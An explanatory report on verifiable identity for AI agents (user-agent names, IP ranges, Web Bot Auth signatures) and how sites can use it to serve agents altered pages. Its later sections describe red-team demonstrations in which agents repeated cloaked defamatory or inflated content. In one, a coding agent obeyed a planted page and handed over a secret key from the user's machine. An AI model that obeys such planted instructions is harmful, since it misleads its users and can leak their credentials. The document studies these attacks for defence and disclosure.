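# Verifiable Identity for AI Agents and the Targeting of Altered Web Content

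## How a website recognises a visitor and decides what to send

AI agents are programs that request web pages on a person's behalf and sometimes act on those pages, for example by filling in a form or placing an order. An agent's vendor is the company or project that operates it, such as OpenAI for the agents in ChatGPT or Anthropic for those in Claude. Agents are newer visitors than people and search engines, and site owners, vendors and standards bodies are still working out how agents should identify themselves and how sites may treat those they identify.

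A few years ago, a person comparing savings accounts at five banks would have opened each bank's website and read the rates. Now they can ask an agent to open the pages and give them a short answer. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, point out that the answer is trustworthy only if the agent receives the page that its user would have seen at the same address. The web's basic protocol does not guarantee this.

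### One request, from the agent to the bank

To read a bank's savings page, the agent's software looks up the bank's domain name to find a numerical network address, opens an encrypted connection to that address, and sends a short text message. The message contains the path of the page and a set of headers, which are labelled lines of extra information. The HTTP standard, which the RFC Editor published in June 2022, defines these messages and gives a minimal example in which a client requests a file called hello.txt. Three headers specify the client program (curl, a command-line download tool), the host, and the user's preferred languages (English, then Māori). The reply starts with the status code 200, meaning success, followed by the server's headers and the 51 bytes of the file.

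A web address identifies a resource, and a server may hold several versions of it. Choosing a version based on what the request reveals is called "proactive negotiation" in the standard. The server can use stated preferences, such as a header asking for Danish first and British English second. It can also use information the client didn't offer as a preference, including its network address and parts of the name it sends. The protocol doesn't check that the versions agree with one another, so their agreement depends entirely on whoever wrote the rule for choosing.

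A server can disclose that it chose between versions of the content by sending a Vary response header. The header lists the parts of the request that may have affected the choice, or contains an asterisk if something else, such as the network address, may have affected it. Servers may omit the header, so its absence doesn't prove that no choice was made.

Another machine often reads the request before the bank's own server does. Many sites use a content delivery network (CDN), which answers requests for the site from computers close to the visitor and filters out unwanted traffic. Two CDNs, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49% of the popular sites that Chen and colleagues measured. A CDN can refuse a request, answer it with a stored copy of the page, produce a different version of the page, or pass the request to the bank's server, which can then choose what to send. After the page arrives, its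 scripts can inspect the browser and change what the page displays.

A website can choose which page to send with a one-line rule, such as "if the client's name contains 'ChatGPT-User', send page B". The agent then receives page B with the usual success code, and the reply need not contain any sign that page A exists.

### Four kinds of signal

To apply a rule like that, the site has to tell visitors apart. Chen and colleagues sort the available signals into four classes: the declared name and other headers, the network address, the technical traits of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time. Commercial bot-detection services check all four.

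The simplest way to recognise a visitor is by the name it gives. Almost every client sends a user-agent string, a line of free text that identifies the software. A phone gets the mobile layout of a news site because its string mentions Android. OpenAI publishes the string for ChatGPT-User, the program that retrieves pages when a ChatGPT user's question calls for them. The string begins with the same boilerplate that browsers send, then gives the name ChatGPT-User and a version number. Anyone can copy this string. The HTTP standard discourages clients from using another program's name, but it allows servers to assume that a client doing so wants the pages made for that program.

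A visitor can also declare its identity in other headers, which may not match the user-agent string. In August 2025 the developer Simon Willison looked at the headers that ChatGPT's browsing agent sent. The user-agent string was the same as ordinary Chrome's, but a separate header identified the agent as ChatGPT and came with a cryptographic signature that a site could check.

A site can use a visitor's network address to estimate where the connection comes from and identify who provides it. An online shop uses the location to show prices in pounds to a visitor in London. The site can also distinguish a home broadband line from a data centre, which matters because few people browse from data centres. An address is harder to fake than the name a program gives for itself, because the server sends its reply to that address and a client that gave someone else's would never receive the page. Several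 vendors publish the address ranges their programs use, so a site can check whether a visitor's address matches the name it gives.

A visitor's technical traits form a fingerprint. Some come from the start of the encrypted connection, when different programs propose different settings. Others come from scripts in the page, which can read the screen resolution, time zone and installed plugins. The site can also detect that a client does not run scripts. Banks use this kind of signal when they email customers about a login from a new device. A client can imitate some of these traits with effort. For their measurements, Chen and colleagues used a simple download program that reproduced Chrome's connection settings.

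Behaviour takes the longest to collect. A ticket seller may slow down a visitor who reloads the seating plan forty times in a minute, and a site can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes agents that paste a whole text into a box at once, or whose pointer jumps to a button without crossing the page.

The order in which these signals arrive limits what a site can do with them. The bank's server has the address and the connection settings before it reads the request, and the name comes with the request. Script-based traits and behaviour become available only after the bank has sent the first page. If the saver's agent fetches one page and leaves, the bank has very little behaviour to analyse and must use the earlier signals to choose which version to send.

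### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

Vendors operate several kinds of automated visitor, and only some of them are agents working for a particular person. Training crawlers collect text for building future models and search crawlers build an index for later searches, and neither has a user waiting. An on-demand fetcher retrieves a page when a user's question calls for it, and a browsing agent operates a full browser, clicking, typing and scrolling to carry out a task.

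| Kind | Examples | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Vendor's servers |
| Search crawler | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | Vendor's servers |
| On-demand fetcher | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | Vendor's servers |
| Browsing agent, hosted | Claude-Agent, Google-Agent | Vendor's servers |
| Browsing agent, local | Claude for Chrome | User's own browser |

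The separate names let a site owner treat each purpose differently. A bank can keep its pages out of training data and still appear in AI search results. Sites usually do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the programs a site wants to keep off some or all of its pages. Vendors disagree about whether the file applies to a program acting for a user. Anthropic applies it to Claude-User. According to OpenAI's documentation, the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person started the request. Google gives the same reason for generally ignoring robots.txt in its user-triggered fetchers.

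If a bank altered its savings page for a training crawler, the effect on later answers would be slow and hard to predict, because the page would be one of a vast number in the training data. If the bank altered the page for an on-demand fetcher, it would affect one person's answer within seconds. A browsing agent could also open a savings account for that person based on the altered page.

Browsing agents come in two forms, which look very different to the bank. The hosted form runs a browser on the vendor's machines. In March 2026, Google introduced the name Google-Agent for its hosted agents, and it publishes the address ranges their requests come from. The local form runs on the user's computer, as an extension or a complete browser. Wang and colleagues explain that its requests often leave from a home network with a generic Chrome string, so the name and address alone do not distinguish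 it from a person.

A local agent may also use the saver's own accounts. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, a 2025 study, reports that such an agent can reach saved credentials, email, calendars and financial accounts inside the browser. If the saver is logged in at one of the five banks, that bank's server recognises the visitor as a known customer, apparently looking at savings rates. Vendors have started to give people some control over this. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* describes a browser built into a Claude app that lets users decide which parts of their online identity the agent may use.

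### Cloaking and the missing witness

Websites were sending different pages to different visitors before AI agents existed, and the best-known abuse of this practice involves search engines. Google's spam policies define cloaking as presenting different content to users and to search engines "with the intent to manipulate search rankings and mislead users". Examples in the policy include a site that shows search engines a page about travel destinations but shows people a page about discount drugs, and a site that inserts keywords only when the visitor is a search engine. A newspaper may let Google's crawler read paywalled articles, provided the crawler sees what a subscriber would see.

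Google's definition of cloaking depends on the site's intent. Chen and colleagues define agent-targeted cloaking more widely, as sending an agent different content from what a person would receive at the same address, apart from ordinary changes between visits, such as new advertisements and timestamps. The wider definition is necessary here because outsiders can compare two pages far more easily than they can establish why the pages differ. The motive may be hostile, commercial or defensive. A site may defend itself, for example, by sending decoy text to programs that copy its articles. Cloaking can also be helpful, as when a site sends a ready-made page to a client that cannot run the scripts a browser would use to assemble it.

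On a savings page, the bank might leave out of the agent's copy the fact that the advertised rate falls after twelve months. It might also show a different rate, add a paragraph praising the account, or insert an instruction telling the model to rank this bank first. The bank could instead refuse the request with an error or a block page. Refusal differs from cloaking because the agent can detect it and report that one of the five banks is missing from the comparison, whereas an altered copy looks like a normal page.

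Chen and colleagues found a similar case. A major news publisher included a bank's sponsored copy in the pages it sent for every AI name they tried, but not in the pages it sent to browsers.

Search cloaking worked only if people saw the deceptive page. The search engine received the travel page, while the person who clicked the result reached the page about drugs and could report the site, as Google invites users to do. Agent-targeted cloaking lacks this weakness because the deceptive copy goes to the agent, and the saver usually sees only the agent's answer.

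Clicking the link beneath the answer is a limited check, because the saver's browser receives the ordinary page. The saver could notice a plain contradiction, such as the agent reporting 4.9% when the page shows 4.1%, but would probably blame the agent for misreading. If the altered copy merely made the bank sound more reliable than its rivals, the ordinary page would contain nothing that contradicted the answer. A local browsing agent is a partial exception, since the page it reads can also appear on a screen the saver can watch.

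Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reported in May 2026 that the policies now cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in Google Search, and that a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results. That gives a bank a reason not to deceive Google's systems, but the penalty applies within Google's search products, so it does little to protect a saver whose agent belongs to another vendor.

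### The same signal serves both purposes

The HTTP standard recommends that an automated visitor send a header with a working email address, so that a site owner can reach the person responsible if the visitor sends too many requests or faulty ones. The standard also advises against long, detailed user-agent strings, partly because they make it easier to identify a user who does not wish to be identified.

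A bank has good reasons to want to know whether a visitor is an AI agent and which vendor runs it. With that information, it can admit the agent through checks that would stop an unknown script, complain to the vendor when something goes wrong, or charge for access. Vendors want their agents to be recognised for similar reasons. In *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for site owners, OpenAI explains how to admit its hosted browser, which signs its requests, and encourages some sites to let the browser through sign-in and checkout.

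But a site can use the same signal to hold an agent accountable or to single it out. Once the bank's server has established that a request comes from ChatGPT, the rule can admit the agent, bill its vendor, or send it a different table of interest rates.

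## How agents declare and prove who they are

A bank that wants to treat ChatGPT's agent differently from other visitors must first identify which requests come from it. The bank can check the name in the request, the network address, or a cryptographic signature that the vendor attaches. A name is trivial to fake, an address is harder, and a signature is the hardest. For a small vendor, signing requests is also usually cheaper than maintaining addresses that a site can check.

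### Names

Any client can send any user-agent string, so the string doesn't prove who sent it. Cloudflare publishes the string for Claude-User, Anthropic's on-demand fetcher, which contains browser boilerplate, the fetcher's name, a version number and an Anthropic email address. A site owner can send complaints to that address, but if an impostor has copied the string, Anthropic will receive complaints about the impostor's traffic. In slides for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Google pointed out that anyone can change the string in a standard copy of Chrome in less than a minute.

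Sites also use this string to choose layouts, so an agent that runs a real browser may need to present itself as that browser for pages to display properly, even if its operator wants sites to tell it apart from a person. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, gives this conflict as one reason for a new method. The document is the current IETF draft of Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signing automated requests.

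### Addresses

A site can test the name a visitor gives by checking the visitor's IP address against the ranges that the named company publishes. OpenAI lists the ranges for its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, in a file that a site's software can download. Anthropic publishes a list for its crawlers and fetchers, and treats a listed address as confirmation that the visitor is its own.

Reverse DNS gives a similar result without a list. The domain name system (DNS) normally turns a name into an address, and a reverse lookup does the opposite. The bank looks up the name for the visitor's address and checks that it ends in a domain the vendor owns. Whoever controls an address can make the reverse lookup return any name, so the bank then looks up that name and checks that it leads back to the same address. An impostor can't pass this second check without controlling the vendor's domain.

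Either check proves that the request left from an address the vendor claims as its own. That proof is weaker if others can send from the same address. Google's slides describe address checks as viable only when a crawler has its own address ranges, and as a serious problem for new crawlers. A small vendor typically rents servers from a cloud platform, which may give the same addresses to other customers. Meunier and Major add that the platform publishes these addresses as its own, the vendor publishes them again, and little connects the vendor's list to the company renting the machines. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and slow, and the block may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

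Even large vendors have had trouble publishing address ranges. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic published none because it used its service providers' public addresses. Anthropic has since published a list. An address list can't cover a local browsing agent, because the agent uses its user's own connection.

A vendor could instead agree on a secret password with each site and send it with every request. Meunier and Major reject this for anything beyond a few partnerships. The vendor would have to approach every site on the web, and each site that held a copy of the password could leak it.

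### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys, so the vendor never has to share a secret. It builds on RFC 9421, a general IETF standard from February 2024 for signing web messages, and adds rules for automated clients.

The vendor first generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it publishes. Software that holds the private key can compute a signature for a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the text, but can't use that key to sign anything.

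The vendor publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file on its own domain at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces OpenAI's directory as it stood in 2025. It held a single key for Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025.

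The agent then adds three headers to its requests. `Signature-Agent` gives the location of the directory. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and details such as its expiry time. `Signature` contains the signature itself. In the request below, an agent whose vendor owns `vendor.example` asks `bank.example` for its savings page. The request follows the minimum rules of Meunier and Major's draft and uses the identifier of a test key from that draft. The label "fetcher" links the three headers, and three dots replace the 88-character signature. A backslash at the end of a line means the line continues below.

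```
GET /savings HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Signature-Agent: fetcher="https://vendor.example"
Signature-Input: fetcher=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="fetcher")\
 ;tag="web-bot-auth"\
 ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"\
 ;created=1796083200\
 ;expires=1796083260
Signature: fetcher=:...:
```

The agent does not sign the request as it stands. It signs a short text assembled from parts of the request, which RFC 9421 calls the signature base:

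```
"@authority": bank.example
"signature-agent";key="fetcher": "https://vendor.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="fetcher")\
 ;tag="web-bot-auth"\
 ;keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U"\
 ;created=1796083200\
 ;expires=1796083260
```

The draft makes five of these fields compulsory, with a choice for the first.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
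|---|---|---|
| `@authority` | bank.example | Ties the signature to the site's domain. The vendor may cover the full page address, `@target-uri`, instead |
| `created` | Midnight (UTC) on 1 December 2026 | Start of validity, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `expires` | One minute later | End of validity. The draft recommends 24 hours at most |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, meaning a short value computed from it | Picks the right key out of the directory |
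| `tag` | web-bot-auth | Lets a site discard signatures made for other purposes |

The signature must also cover the Signature-Agent header. A vendor may add the name of the algorithm and a nonce, a random value meant for a single use, but the example omits both.

The agent doesn't send the signature base, because the site can rebuild it from the request. The bank's server, or more often its CDN, does the following:

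1. It reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory from that domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key in that directory whose hash matches `keyid`.
3. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received.
4. It checks the signature against that text with the public key, and checks that the signature has not expired.

If someone had changed the domain or the expiry time in transit, the rebuilt text would differ from the signed text and the check would fail. In real traffic, the headers Willison captured from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025 contain the same key identifier as the directory Castle reproduced.

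If the vendor's directory is down and the site has no stored copy, the site can't tell whether the signature is good. Meunier and Major want sites to record such a request as unverified, separately from one whose signature fails. For sites that can't wait for the check, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests sending the page at once, checking the signature afterwards, and penalising the caller's later requests if the signature is false.

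At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised an early objection about impersonation through the directory, warning that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). The September 2026 draft guards against several forms of impersonation. Suppose an impostor publishes its own key on its own domain and visits a bank, whose server stores the key. The impostor then sends a second request, signed with the same key but naming chatgpt.com as the place to find it. If the server searched its stored keys by identifier alone, it would find a match and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI could not prevent this, because the server would never consult OpenAI's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address that supplied it. They also recommend that a directory sign its reply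 with each key it lists, because a domain that had only copied someone else's public key could not produce that signature.

### Replay, expiry and stolen keys

A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed the text, but not that the same party sent the request. Anyone who sees the headers can copy them into their own request until the signature expires. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders on the network, so the parties most likely to copy them are those that handle the request after decryption, such as a CDN. They can't use the copy at another bank, because the signed text names the domain. At the same bank, the signature in the example would work for any page and any action, because it covers neither the path nor the method (which distinguishes, for example, reading a page from submitting a form).

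A vendor can narrow this gap by signing more of each request. The signature on the ChatGPT request that Willison captured covered the method and path as well as the domain, and expired after an hour. Such a signature still doesn't cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent also signs a hash of them. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only retrieves pages, and because hashing would force agents to hold back data they would otherwise stream. This reasoning fits crawlers and fetchers better than browsing agents. When an agent applies for a savings account, the details in the application matter most, and a signature that follows only the minimum rules doesn't cover them.

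Short expiry times are the simplest defence against copied requests. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare advises about one minute, far below the draft's 24 hours, because Cloudflare does not check whether a nonce has been used before. Such a check would catch a copied request immediately, but every server that might receive the copy would have to share a record of used nonces. The March version of the draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026), advised agents to include a nonce. The September version adds no such requirement and refers implementers to RFC 9421.

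Vendors also replace their keys from time to time. A site recognises a vendor by the address of its directory, so the vendor keeps its reputation when its key changes. The vendor publishes the new key beside the old one, switches to it, and then removes the old one.

Theft is harder to handle because the protocol has no way to revoke a key. The vendor can delete the stolen key from its directory, but a site with a stored copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it fetches a new one. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day. During that time the thief can sign new requests in the vendor's name, and the vendor has no channel for warning the sites.

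### What signing costs a small vendor

To sign requests, a vendor needs a domain, a key pair and a small file on a web server. Free signing software is available for several programming languages. The signature works from any IP address, including one shared with other customers of a cloud platform, so the vendor avoids the main expense of address checks. A small company's identity can therefore be as hard to forge as Google's.

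Sites don't necessarily act on that identity. Cloudflare requires vendors to register their key directory before it counts their traffic as verified, according to Rijo, and a technical explainer titled *web-bot-auth* adds that it accepts only Ed25519 keys, although the draft allows others. The protocol doesn't stop a badly behaved operator from abandoning one domain and starting again on another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them from one visit to the next. A site has little reason to trust a signature from a domain it has never seen, so established vendors keep an advantage over new ones even when both sign their requests.

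Signing also suits hosted agents better than local ones. If a vendor put its private key in a browser extension, any user could extract the key and sign requests as the vendor.

### Who signs and who checks

Adoption in late 2026 is real but patchy, and it is concentrated in hosted browsers.

| Program | Vendor | Signed requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | OpenAI | All |
| Google-Agent | Google | Some; Google gives no figure |
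| AgentCore Browser | Amazon | Optional; preview began in October 2025 |
| Browser Run | Cloudflare | Key directory published; no figure given |
| ClaudeBot, Claude-User, Claude-SearchBot | Anthropic | None mentioned; Anthropic offers an address list |

OpenAI has made the clearest commitment. Its documentation for site owners describes the three headers as part of each request from the Cloud browser. Google is more cautious. Its *Changelog* dates its signing guidance to 4 May 2026, about six weeks after it introduced the name Google-Agent. The guidance calls the work experimental and tells site owners to keep relying on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings as well. Google says this is because sites have built decades of systems and policies around those older methods, and because it is still evaluating how the protocol would affect the web. A site that rejected every unsigned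 request under the name Google-Agent would therefore turn away genuine visits.

Amazon presents signing as a way for agents to get work done. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) says that security filters treat all automated traffic as suspicious, so agents often need a person to step in and finish the task. Browserbase, which rents out hosted browsers for agents, makes a similar case in *Showing up on the web with agent identity* and describes itself as a partner of Cloudflare in developing the protocol.

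OpenAI says that the CDNs Akamai and Cloudflare, the bot-detection firm HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel verify its signatures automatically. Rijo adds that Shopify and Stytch have shipped support, and that Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare on agent payment schemes that use the same underlying technology. A bank that uses one of these services doesn't have to write any cryptographic code. A Cloudflare customer creates a rule that matches a detection number for ChatGPT, and an Akamai customer picks "ChatGPT Agent" from a list and sets the action to "Allow". Even with a site's permission, the Cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments at launch.

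The standard is unfinished. Cloudflare proposed the protocol in May 2025 and was verifying signatures on live traffic by July, three months before the IETF approved a working group for it. When the group met in November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first. Campbell also suggested a simpler alternative, mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection. In Meunier and Major's design, the client signs the web request instead, so the proof still reaches the site's own server when a CDN forwards the request.

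The group had aimed to send finished specifications to the IETF's steering group by 30 April 2026. It adopted the signature draft as a working document only on 1 September, according to the history page for the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The group has also been considering an alternative. The IETF's agenda (2026) for its July meeting gave 40 minutes to request signing and another 40 to anonymous authentication, which would let an agent prove that it is legitimate without naming its vendor. Site owners who deploy Web Bot Auth now are relying on a draft that may still change. The September version made the Signature-Agent header compulsory, whereas the March version only recommended it.

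### What a signature leaves unproved

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature only connects a request to a key and the key to a web address. It gives no evidence about who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent may also add and sign a header describing its purpose, but the signature would show only that the agent made the statement.

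The protocol doesn't require an agent to state which model it uses. A vendor can replace the model or change its instructions and keep signing with the same key. A bank that has had good experiences with signed requests from one address can't see what software is making the decisions on a given day, so it is relying on the vendor's general conduct.

For some services, the signature doesn't identify the company that built the agent. Cloudflare lists itself as the operator of Browser Run, a hosted browser that its customers use for many purposes. Amazon signs AgentCore traffic with one key for the whole service, though according to Rijo it plans separate keys for customers. The draft lets two parties sign one request, so an agent and the hosted browser it uses can each add a signature. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether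 the agent had authorised it to do so.

The signature also does not identify the person behind the request. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a separate category of "signed agents" for programs that act for end users rather than for their operator. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* marks that agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The signature is OpenAI's whether the user is comparing savings accounts or testing stolen passwords. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals, because sites could use such keys to track them, though a vendor can attach a separate identifier for each user by other means.

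These gaps limit what the site learns about the agent, but the agent learns even less about the site. The encrypted connection already assures the agent that it has reached the bank's domain, and signing the request adds nothing to that. The protocol does not require the site to send an agent that signs its requests the same page that other visitors get. In fact, Meunier and Major list "Providing different content to bots" as a use case. To do this, a site needs only to recognise the address in the signature, whatever its reason for sending a different page.

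Signing the reply as well would not close this gap. RFC 9421 allows servers to sign their responses, and Web Bot Auth already uses that option for key directories. A signed savings page would give the agent lasting evidence of what the bank had sent it, which could help in a later dispute. The signature would not show what the bank sent to anyone else, because the bank could validly sign two different tables of rates.

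## How a reliable identity helps a site target altered content

A bank that shows AI agents an altered savings page risks someone else seeing it. A journalist who noticed that the bank quotes one rate to people and another to ChatGPT could report it, and a regulator might have grounds to act. Whether the bank takes that risk depends largely on how reliably it can distinguish agents from other visitors.

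### When altering a page pays

Suppose the bank has classed a visitor as an agent. Let q be the chance that the visitor really is an agent working for a user. Let g be what the bank gains by showing that agent the altered page, and L what it loses if the visitor turns out to be a person or an auditor. Altering the page pays on average when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

```
q × g > (1 − q) × L
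```

Solving for q gives a threshold:

```
q > L / (g + L)
```

For illustration, if g is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98, so the bank must be right about slightly more than 98 of every 100 visitors it classes as agents. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to g. If the altered copy merely praised the account, the loss from exposure might be five times the gain, and the threshold would fall to 0.83. If a regulated bank showed agents a false interest rate, the loss could be thousands of times the gain.

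The threshold applies only to visitors the bank classes as agents. An agent that the bank fails to recognise gets the ordinary page, and the bank loses only a chance to influence it. A rule based on names would miss agents that present themselves as Chrome, but the bank can use a strict rule that misses most agents, as long as the rule almost never classes a person as an agent.

The table compares three rules the bank might use. It shows the bank's average result per altered page when g is 1. All the values of q and L are invented.

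| Rule | q | Result if L = 50 | Result if L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the connection and browser | 0.90 | −4.1 | −499 |
| Agent's name | 0.999 | +0.95 | −4.0 |
| Agent's name and a valid signature | 0.99999 | +1.0 | +0.95 |

With these numbers, the name alone is good enough unless exposure would do the bank serious harm, in which case it also needs the signature. Requiring a signature makes the bank much less likely to get caught. Over 1,000 altered pages, the chance that at least one goes to the wrong visitor is about 63% if the bank relies on the name and about 1% if it also requires a signature.

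The formula omits the chance that a person who receives the altered page won't notice anything odd, so L has to be an average over those who notice and those who don't. An auditor compares two copies of the page, so they are much more likely to notice the alteration, and they are also more likely to publish the result.

### What a signature adds to a name

People almost never send an agent's name, such as ChatGPT-User, because they would have to change their browser's settings or write a small program to do it. A rule based on the name therefore spares nearly all of the bank's human customers without cryptography. The news publisher that inserted a bank's sponsored copy into pages it served to requests with AI names did not require proof of identity. Chen and colleagues received the sponsored version by sending requests under those names from a campus network.

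Impostors also use the agent's name. Many of them run scrapers, which collect text in bulk, and are unlikely to complain about an altered page. The bank worries instead about auditors, who fetch the page once as a browser and once under the agent's name and compare the results.

An outside researcher auditing a site can copy any agent's name and use many kinds of network, but can't send a request from a vendor's own addresses or sign one as the vendor, because only the vendor holds the private key. Chen and colleagues ran their tests from a campus, a home line and a data centre, and checked that none of the three appeared in the eleven address lists that vendors publish. If a site had altered its pages only for verified agents, those tests would have missed it, so Chen and colleagues treat their rates of altered content as lower bounds on this kind of cloaking.

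A signature changes little for a large vendor with its own addresses, because the vendor's published address list already excludes outsiders. It makes more difference for a small vendor that rents servers from a cloud platform, because an auditor can rent a machine on the same platform and may get an address that looks just like the vendor's. If the site also requires the vendor's signature, the auditor can no longer use such an address to pass as the vendor's agent.

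Outsiders can get around the problem on a small scale by using the vendor's product. Chen and colleagues asked Claude's fetch tool to retrieve 326 web addresses, after confirming on their own server that it sent the name Claude-User from Anthropic's published IP range. A site has no obvious way to tell such a request from an ordinary user's. But the researchers sent only a few of these requests per minute, whereas their main sweep from the campus made 354,204 requests. They also recorded only whether the tool received content, met a block page, declined to fetch the page or hit an error, so they tested access more than the wording of what sites returned.

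A large audit of what verified agents receive therefore needs the vendor's help. Chen and colleagues estimate that a vendor could rerun their whole comparison from its own addresses in an afternoon. The vendor could also let outside researchers send bulk requests through its fetcher and return the pages to them unaltered. In both cases the vendor would have a say in which sites get audited and whether anyone learns the results.

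Auditors can also rent a hosted browser on a platform such as Amazon's, which uses a single signing key for all customers. A site then can't use the signature to tell a researcher from any other customer. If each customer had a separate key, the site could learn which one belongs to the researcher and return the ordinary page to requests signed with it.

Meunier and Major only list serving bots different content as a use case. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft written for the same IETF group, discusses the practice at more length. A site might give a trusted bot extra information, or withhold or change information for a bot it doesn't trust. Nottingham knows of only anecdotal evidence that withholding is more common, and gives the example of sites that don't want bots to see their prices. In most cases the site needs to connect a specific bot with a real-world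 organisation.

Nottingham expects controversy where the bot hasn't agreed to the changes. Some people defend a site's right to choose what it says to each audience, while others worry about the loss of transparency, particularly when the site is powerful. Nottingham also notes that a bot which sites can't distinguish from a browser could probably still operate. Such a bot would see the page that people see, but an auditor would also need the verified agent's copy to compare it with.

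### Two demonstrations on test sites

In autumn 2025, two groups built websites to test whether agents would accept content meant only for them. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two experiments by SPLX, a company that sells security products for AI systems. In both experiments, the server chose which page to send by looking for the names of AI tools in the request.

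The first experiment used the portfolio site of a fictional designer from Portland, Oregon. People saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI tools visiting the same address received a page that described the designer as a saboteur with a record of failed projects and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the hostile version, and neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity flagged the inconsistency. But SPLX had invented the designer, so the tools presumably had no independent source to contradict the page, and a real person with a public record would be a harder target.

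For the second experiment, SPLX wrote a fictional job advertisement, a set of hiring criteria and five résumés, each on its own page. Four of the résumés were the same for every visitor. The fifth showed AI tools a version with grander job titles and additional leadership claims. Atlas scored that candidate 88 out of 100 and ranked her first. SPLX then gave the same model the versions that people see, as local files, and her score fell to 26, the lowest of the five.

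This comparison changed the résumé's source as well as its wording, because the model read web pages the first time and local files the second. The other four candidates' résumés also moved from the web to local files, but their scores stayed at 78, 38, 34 and 27, so the altered wording is by far the most likely cause of the drop. SPLX does not report any repeat runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also tested a large alteration, and a bank that changed one sentence might see a much smaller effect.

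Zychlinski (2025) tested a more harmful kind of alteration in *A Whole New World*. Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, built an internal site with a page of technical documentation for programmers. People saw the documentation, but when the server recognised an agent, it instead sent instructions to prove the agent's identity by handing over a secret key from the user's computer. An agent that complied would then receive the real documentation, so it could finish the task and the user would have no reason to suspect a theft.

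Zychlinski tried the attack on Cursor, a coding assistant, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and reports that it succeeded in all cases. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or how often the server mistook a person for an agent. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A coding assistant is an unusually exposed target because it can run commands on its user's machine. A fetcher that only returns a page's text to a vendor's server would have had no such key to leak.

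Like the bank's threshold, Zychlinski's design is cautious. The server sends the harmful page only when the signs strongly indicate an agent, and it sends the harmless version to people, known security crawlers and any visitor it can't identify. The signs include names and addresses that vendors publish themselves, and Zychlinski thinks publishing them makes agents easier to detect.

Both demonstrations show that the technique is feasible, but neither measures how common it is. Zychlinski leaves a large search for real cases to future work. SPLX did not need a signature, which is more relevant to judging a signature's value.

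### From any agent to one customer

In these examples, the site only had to recognise that a visitor was an agent. With more information about the visitor, a site can be more selective about which agents it misleads and how.

A vendor's name lets a site weigh the risk separately for each vendor. Google can push a site down in its search results, so a bank might show Google's agents the unaltered page and change it only for a start-up's agents. Chen and colleagues found that the news publisher with the sponsored copy made a similar distinction, sending Googlebot, Google's search crawler, the same page as browsers. They don't establish whether fear of Google was the reason.

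Knowing which model an agent uses would help a site word its hidden instructions, because an instruction that works on one model may fail on another. Zychlinski warns that an attacker who identifies the model can exploit its known weaknesses. Since the signature doesn't name the model, the attacker would have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

A site could also try to recognise one running copy of an agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that people at a recent IETF meeting discussed the difference between identifying software and identifying one instance of it. An instance usually works for one person, and its requests can reveal more than that person's own browsing would. Flanagan's example is a traveller who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount and leaves time for a job interview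 the traveller's employer doesn't know about. An airline that knew the traveller's price limit could show that one agent a fare just below it.

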